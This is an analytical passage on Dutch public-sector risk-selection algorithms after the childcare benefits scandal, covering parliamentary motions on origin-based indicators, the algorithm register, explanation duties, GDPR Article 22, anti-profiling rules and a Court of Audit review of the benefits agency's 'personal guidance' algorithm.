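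Lilian Helder of the right-wing PVV saw nothing racist in using such patterns. She cited figures from Statistics Netherlands showing that people born abroad were registered as suspects more often than people born in the country. Van der Werf replied that Statistics Netherlands had also found people with a migration background to be slightly underrepresented in the crime figures after correction for socio-economic factors. If so, there is no reason to add a penalty for origin to a formula that already counts those factors. This is a good argument for neutral indicators, because it suggests that they are more accurate as well as less offensive. The privacy regulator had reasoned similarly about the tax authority's citizenship indicator.

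The results may still change very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police chief has 25 officers for two districts. The first has 4,000 residents with a migration background and 3,000 on low incomes, and the second has 1,000 of each. Dividing the officers by origin gives the first district 20 and the second 5. Dividing them by income gives about 19 and 6. Switching to income makes a large difference only where origin and poverty do not go together, for example in a poor village with few migrants.

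Postcode has the same effect in a segregated city, and income had it in the benefits system. If citizenship had been removed from the selection, the Polish mother in the earlier example would not have received extra points, but citizens and non-citizens as groups would still not have had an equal chance of a check as long as non-citizens were more often poor.

Under equal-treatment law, a rule that refers to ethnic origin discriminates directly, while one that refers to postcode or income can discriminate indirectly if it disadvantages an ethnic group more than others. Indirect discrimination is unlawful unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. An agency that switches to neutral indicators therefore still has to show that its checks find enough to justify the unequal burden.

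In another debate in the 2022–2023 session, Leijten gave the example of an algorithm Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. According to the Tweede Kamer record, she said that people scored high if they were single, female, on welfare and of another nationality. Using single status as a criterion can pick out mothers who raise children alone, even though it sounds neutral. Leijten exaggerated when she said that such a person simply "is" a fraudster, since a high score should lead only to a check. In the benefits scandal, though, officials had treated suspicion as proof.

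Van Baarle's demand for a formula without even indirect references to origin would deal with all these cases, but no formula could meet it literally, since income, housing, age and education all vary with origin to some degree. The minister's promise to drop one criterion was too narrow, because it left open what the replacement would do. Testing the outcome for each group would be more informative than either, but someone would have to know the origin of the people concerned, which is the kind of data the tax authority should not have kept.

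Leijten also saw a problem with supposedly objective crime figures. She said some very unsafe neighbourhoods seem to have little crime on paper because residents hardly ever report it. A formula based on reports would send too few officers there.

In their July motion, Van der Werf and Kuik asked for "objective criteria" and named police response times and cross-border problems as examples. Response times at least measure the service residents receive, without any assumption about who they are. But the word "objective" rules out little, since Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had used it in April to describe the data in the old formula, which included the number of non-Western residents.

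## What became of the demands for transparency and safeguards, 2021 to 2026

In May 2019, months before a state secretary resigned over the benefits scandal, Verhoeven (D66) and Van der Molen (CDA) asked the government for a guideline on algorithms that could seriously affect citizens' rights (*Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, 2019). The guideline was to include an impact analysis of both the data and the algorithm, and rules on publication. The two members also asked for a proposal on supervision.

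Much of what was demanded now exists. The interior ministry's letter to the House, *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025), lists a human-rights impact assessment for algorithms, a central collection of rules and tools, and a department at the privacy regulator that coordinates supervision. These measures help officials and supervisors, but they do not tell parents when an algorithm has selected their file.

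### The algorithm register

In October 2021, Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, asked the government to make registration compulsory in the algorithm register it had already announced, so that people could check how the state reached decisions about them. None of the seven signatories belonged to the governing coalition.

Eighteen months later the register was still voluntary. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023) records a motion in which Leijten noted that the register omitted many algorithms, gave no information about the content of the algorithms in use, and exempted law enforcement altogether. The House voted on her motion on 4 April 2023, along with two by Slootweg and several other motions.

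| Request | Result | CDA vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people within two years which data and algorithms lay behind a decision (Slootweg) | Adopted unanimously | For |
| Strengthen people's legal position against faulty decisions based on algorithms (Slootweg) | Adopted unanimously | For |
| End the blanket exemption for law enforcement in the register (Leijten) | Adopted | Against |
| Oblige public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms (Van Baarle and Kathmann) | Rejected | Against |
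| Define "high-risk algorithm" and list those in government use (Van Baarle and Kathmann) | Rejected | Against |
| Study the use of expert teams with full access to an algorithm (Kathmann and others) | Adopted | For |

All four coalition parties opposed compulsory registration. Omtzigt, who had left the CDA and sat as an independent, voted for it. Kuik belonged to the CDA group at the time, but the record does not list individual votes. The CDA's positions on individual notices and a public register are compatible, since a notice can help a parent contest her own case, while a register lets journalists and researchers look for a pattern across thousands of cases.

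Slootweg (2023), in *Motie van het lid Slootweg*, argued that many people did not know that public bodies used algorithms to decide who qualified for a scheme, although they felt the consequences. Six months before his two-year deadline passed in the spring of 2025, Koekkoek, Van Baarle and Kathmann (2024), in *Motie van het lid Koekkoek c.s*, observed that public bodies often still did not mention their algorithms in decisions, and that no law explicitly required them to. They asked the government to urge public bodies to start mentioning them before the law changed. The interior ministry has since pointed to a website that explains which personal data the government uses for its decisions and where they come from. This covers part of what Slootweg wanted, but it does not tell each person which algorithms an agency used in her case.

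The government's guidance for the register distinguishes high-risk AI from "impactful algorithms", which include those that select people for checks. The second category matters because a selection method can do harm without being AI. The points system in the tax authority's 2010 memo, for example, was only a list of additions and deductions.

In February 2025 Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC asked every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms. Szabó, the state secretary for digital affairs, wanted the register filled by the end of that year. During the debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Ergin of DENK said that only 4% of algorithms were in it. He gave no source, and any such percentage depends on an estimate of how many algorithms the government has, a number the House was still trying to find out. But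 Six Dijkstra also described the register in his motion as filled only to a very limited extent, and Szabó did not dispute the figure.

### The proposed duty to explain decisions

Dutch public bodies must already give reasons for their decisions under the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht). This duty was not written with algorithms in mind. The courts have adapted it case by case, so agencies apply it in different ways.

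The government asked the public whether the act needed extra rules and received sixteen responses. A group of legal scholars led by A.C.M. Meuwese proposed adding to the article on reasons a requirement that an agency that had used an algorithm explain in plain language which data it had used and which decision rules it had applied. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom suggested something similar. The association of municipalities wanted clear limits, so that agencies and judges would not have to work out what a general principle required.

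Such a duty to explain would help more if it covered the selection as well as the final decision. In the earlier example of the two mothers, an employee looked at the Polish mother's file because of her score, but the stated reason for any reclaim would have been her missing receipt. A letter explaining only the reclaim would be accurate but would leave out the points for her citizenship. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties left this open, writing that the required explanation might depend on whether an algorithm had taken the whole decision or only contributed a step, such as selecting someone for a check.

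In a February 2025 motion, Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA and Six Dijkstra asked the government to always inform people when an automated risk selection had "led to a decision" and tell them how they could object. That condition could exclude people whom officials check and then clear.

In a Tweede Kamer debate in May 2026, Mpanzu Bamenga of D66 described the case of a student called Sheila. Two strangers who said they worked for the government came to her home, photographed her belongings, including her underwear, and left without asking any questions. She learned only years later that she had been selected by a discriminatory algorithm, which the student-finance agency DUO used to look for misuse of the grant for students living away from home. The case shows a gap in attaching notices about algorithms to decisions, because Sheila would never have received one if nothing had followed from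 the visit.

By July 2025 the disclosure duty had not become a bill. The government had decided to leave the proposals on algorithms out of a separate draft law changing the rules on giving reasons. The ministry planned meetings with agencies, lawyers and judges, and research into what people would want to know. It reasonably feared creating rules that existed only on paper, since a long technical annex to every benefit letter would help few parents. But the House had asked for disclosure within two years, and the ministry was only starting to investigate how to provide it after that deadline had passed.

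### Whether risk selection needs its own statute

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. National law can make exceptions, but the general Dutch exception does not cover decisions based on profiling. If a risk selection counted as such a decision, an agency would need a specific statute to permit it, and many existing systems might be unlawful.

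After the state's lawyer advised on these selection tools, the House asked the government for a list of all algorithms that might be unlawful. The government then asked the privacy regulator what Article 22 covered. In its advice of 10 October 2024, the regulator concluded that an agency needs no specific statute if it uses the selection only to decide whether to act, for example by making enquiries, and if any consequences for the person follow only after a human has meaningfully considered the case.

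The regulator attached conditions, four of which appear in Six Dijkstra's motion. The agency must periodically investigate and address the risk of discrimination. The human intervention must be meaningful. The selection must not automatically have other significant effects, and the people concerned must be able to know about it.

What makes human intervention meaningful is not yet settled. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het bericht dat bestuursorganen risicoprofilering mogen toepassen* (2025), Van Marum and Struycken, the two responsible state secretaries, summarised the regulator's view that the official must know how the selection works and how it influences the decision, and must at least check whether the assumption behind the selection is true of the person concerned.

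The tax authority's old model would have been hard to justify under this test. Staff did not know which indicators had produced a score, so they could not check the assumption behind it. If the selection itself delayed a payment, it affected the parent before anyone had considered her case.

Van Marum and Struycken wrote that, as far as they knew, agencies used risk selection only in the permitted way. Because selection that met the conditions fell outside the prohibition, they no longer saw a need for a government-wide list of possibly unlawful algorithms. Ergin objected that the government still had a duty to answer the House despite the new legal insight. He asked for a narrower list of only the algorithms whose consequences took effect without meaningful human intervention. Szabó advised the House to vote against this because the government was already filling the register.

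Ergin's argument was the better one, because the legality of a selection now depended on how officials handled the files, which nobody can tell from a system's name. Van Marum and Struycken agreed that without clear documentation of the role profiling had played, it was practically impossible to establish whether a decision rested on profiling alone. They still refused to publish a list of all profiling algorithms, so the House had to rely on their assurance.

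There were also objections to the legal reading itself. Ergin cited a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that a preparatory step can in some circumstances count as an automated decision. Van Marum and Struycken saw no contradiction, because in the cases the regulator had approved, a person still made a meaningful decision after the selection. Their argument holds only if officials do not simply follow the score.

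The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt argued more broadly in the journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* that the regulator had overlooked the right to private life, which the state may restrict only on the basis of a law. Van Marum and Struycken accepted that principle, but thought that the law that gives an agency its task can also provide the basis for processing personal data. The dispute is therefore about how specific the law must be. A parent who reads that an agency shall pay benefits correctly has little reason to expect that it may score her on the age of her citizen service number. But a specific statute is not always enough, since SyRI had one and the court still found it too opaque.

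### Rules against discriminatory selection

On 28 January 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) published a new assessment framework for risk profiling, replacing one from 2021. An agency first asks whether its profile directly or indirectly distinguishes between people by race or nationality. If it does, the agency must show a legitimate aim and proportionate means. According to the institute, neither fully automated risk profiling nor checks that select people directly by race can be justified.

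The framework also requires agencies to look for unintended discrimination. They must test indicators known to stand in for origin. The interior minister's summary in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) lists postcode, neighbourhood and a recently issued citizen service number, the last of which closely resembles an indicator in the tax authority's model. Agencies must also test statistically whether a profile affects some groups disproportionately, which goes further than removing nationality from a model.

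The institute urged agencies to be extremely reluctant to use risk profiling, but the minister considered the practice sometimes useful, partly because it spares people needless checks. She promised to encourage agencies to use the framework.

In May 2026 Bamenga asked Heerma, by then interior minister, how often agencies actually used it. He also asked what had become of his motion for independent testing of fraud-detection algorithms before and during their use. He compared such testing to the periodic inspection of cars. A state commission on discrimination had recommended that the government stop using data-driven profiling to detect fraud and crime. Bamenga asked whether Heerma would follow that recommendation until he could rule out unlawful use, or else prepare a framework law. He also raised the option of random checks.

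Random checks find fewer errors than an accurate profile and burden more parents who made none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 applications contain errors and staff can check 1,000. A random sample would find about 50 errors and burden 950 parents who made none, while a profile three times as accurate would find 150 and burden 850. But a random sample also shows how common errors are in each group, whereas the tax authority's model learned from files that staff had opened because of earlier suspicions. An agency could keep using a profile and test it with a small random sample.

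*Voorstel van wet van de leden Bamenga en Koops* would add a ban on ethnic profiling to the General Administrative Law Act and the Police Act. Every public body would have to do its work without selecting people wholly or partly by race where equal-treatment law forbids the distinction. The bill follows a February 2023 ruling by the court of appeal in The Hague that the border police could not justify using race or ethnicity to select travellers for immigration checks. A state secretary said that day that the ruling would also apply elsewhere in government, but three months later the government wrote that it concerned only those checks.

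The explanatory memorandum gives the benefits scandal as an example of ethnic profiling and cites Statistics Netherlands figures showing that 7,260 of 10,270 affected households, about 70%, had a migration background. The figures show who suffered most, but not how much of the difference came from selection by origin, because low income also made parents more likely to face checks and large reclaims.

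It is also uncertain how much of the tax authority's model the bill would have covered. The memorandum counts nationality as part of "race", but the proposed article mentions only race, and the human rights institute treats the two as separate grounds. A ban on selection "based on" race would be even harder to apply to a model that used income and single parenthood. The framework's statistical test would probably be more useful for such a model.

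### An algorithm meant to help parents

The benefits agency (Dienst Toeslagen) uses an algorithm called "Persoonlijk begeleiden" ("personal guidance") to find parents who may need help with childcare-benefit repayments. If parents accept help, a staff member explains the system, corrects wrong data with their agreement and can help them arrange a repayment plan. The service followed from the government's promise of better help after *Ongekend onrecht*.

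In 2020 the agency began using a model that predicted which parents would get into difficulty. It soon stopped using it because privacy safeguards were missing, then restarted it in 2021. An evaluation then found that the model took too little account of what parents could afford, so staff were offering help to people who said they could easily repay. Since 2022 the agency has used a simple query, which involves no prediction or learning, to rank parents by their number of outstanding reclaims and their ability to pay.

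*Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025), by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the national Court of Audit), describes the algorithm as having great added value. The agency had approached 7,885 parents since 2022, and staff estimated that 80 to 90% of their contacts came from the algorithm. By June 2024 they had completed the process with 1,841 parents and made 1,086 changes to applications, which lowered the amount to be repaid in 536 cases and raised it in 296. Some parents who accepted help therefore had more to repay, although an early correction can also stop a debt from growing.

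The Court of Audit nevertheless found serious weaknesses. The agency had no up-to-date assessment of the privacy risks, so the algorithm did not comply with the GDPR. Staff moved parents' data between systems by hand. The agency had no formal procedure for changing the algorithm and only partly knew who had access to it. It also did not test for indirect discrimination, which could make some groups of parents less likely to be offered help.

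Most troubling, the Court of Audit found that staff who guided parents stored their notes in the agency's general benefits system, where colleagues who dealt with fraud or objections could read them. These staff worked in supervision teams and often had enforcement duties themselves. The system also recorded when a parent refused a correction. The Court could not rule out that a conversation offered as help would lead to a fraud investigation. It reported no such case, but parents who remember the scandal have reason to be careful about what they tell the agency.

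The agency acknowledged that it did not meet all the requirements for responsible use of algorithms, and had begun an improvement programme. The agency gave this algorithm a lower priority, partly because it was meant to help parents and partly because a new predictive model was intended to replace it. The Court of Audit answered that privacy and security matter just as much when an algorithm provides a service, and expected the minister to control the risks better in 2025.

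On 5 December 2026 Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) summarised a *de Volkskrant* report that the agency was still using the algorithm, which had serious flaws, and had not registered it. The algorithm's helpful purpose does not explain why it was missing from the register, because in 2025 Van Marum and Struycken had said that all automated risk-selection tools belonged there, whether used for services, fraud detection or anything in between.
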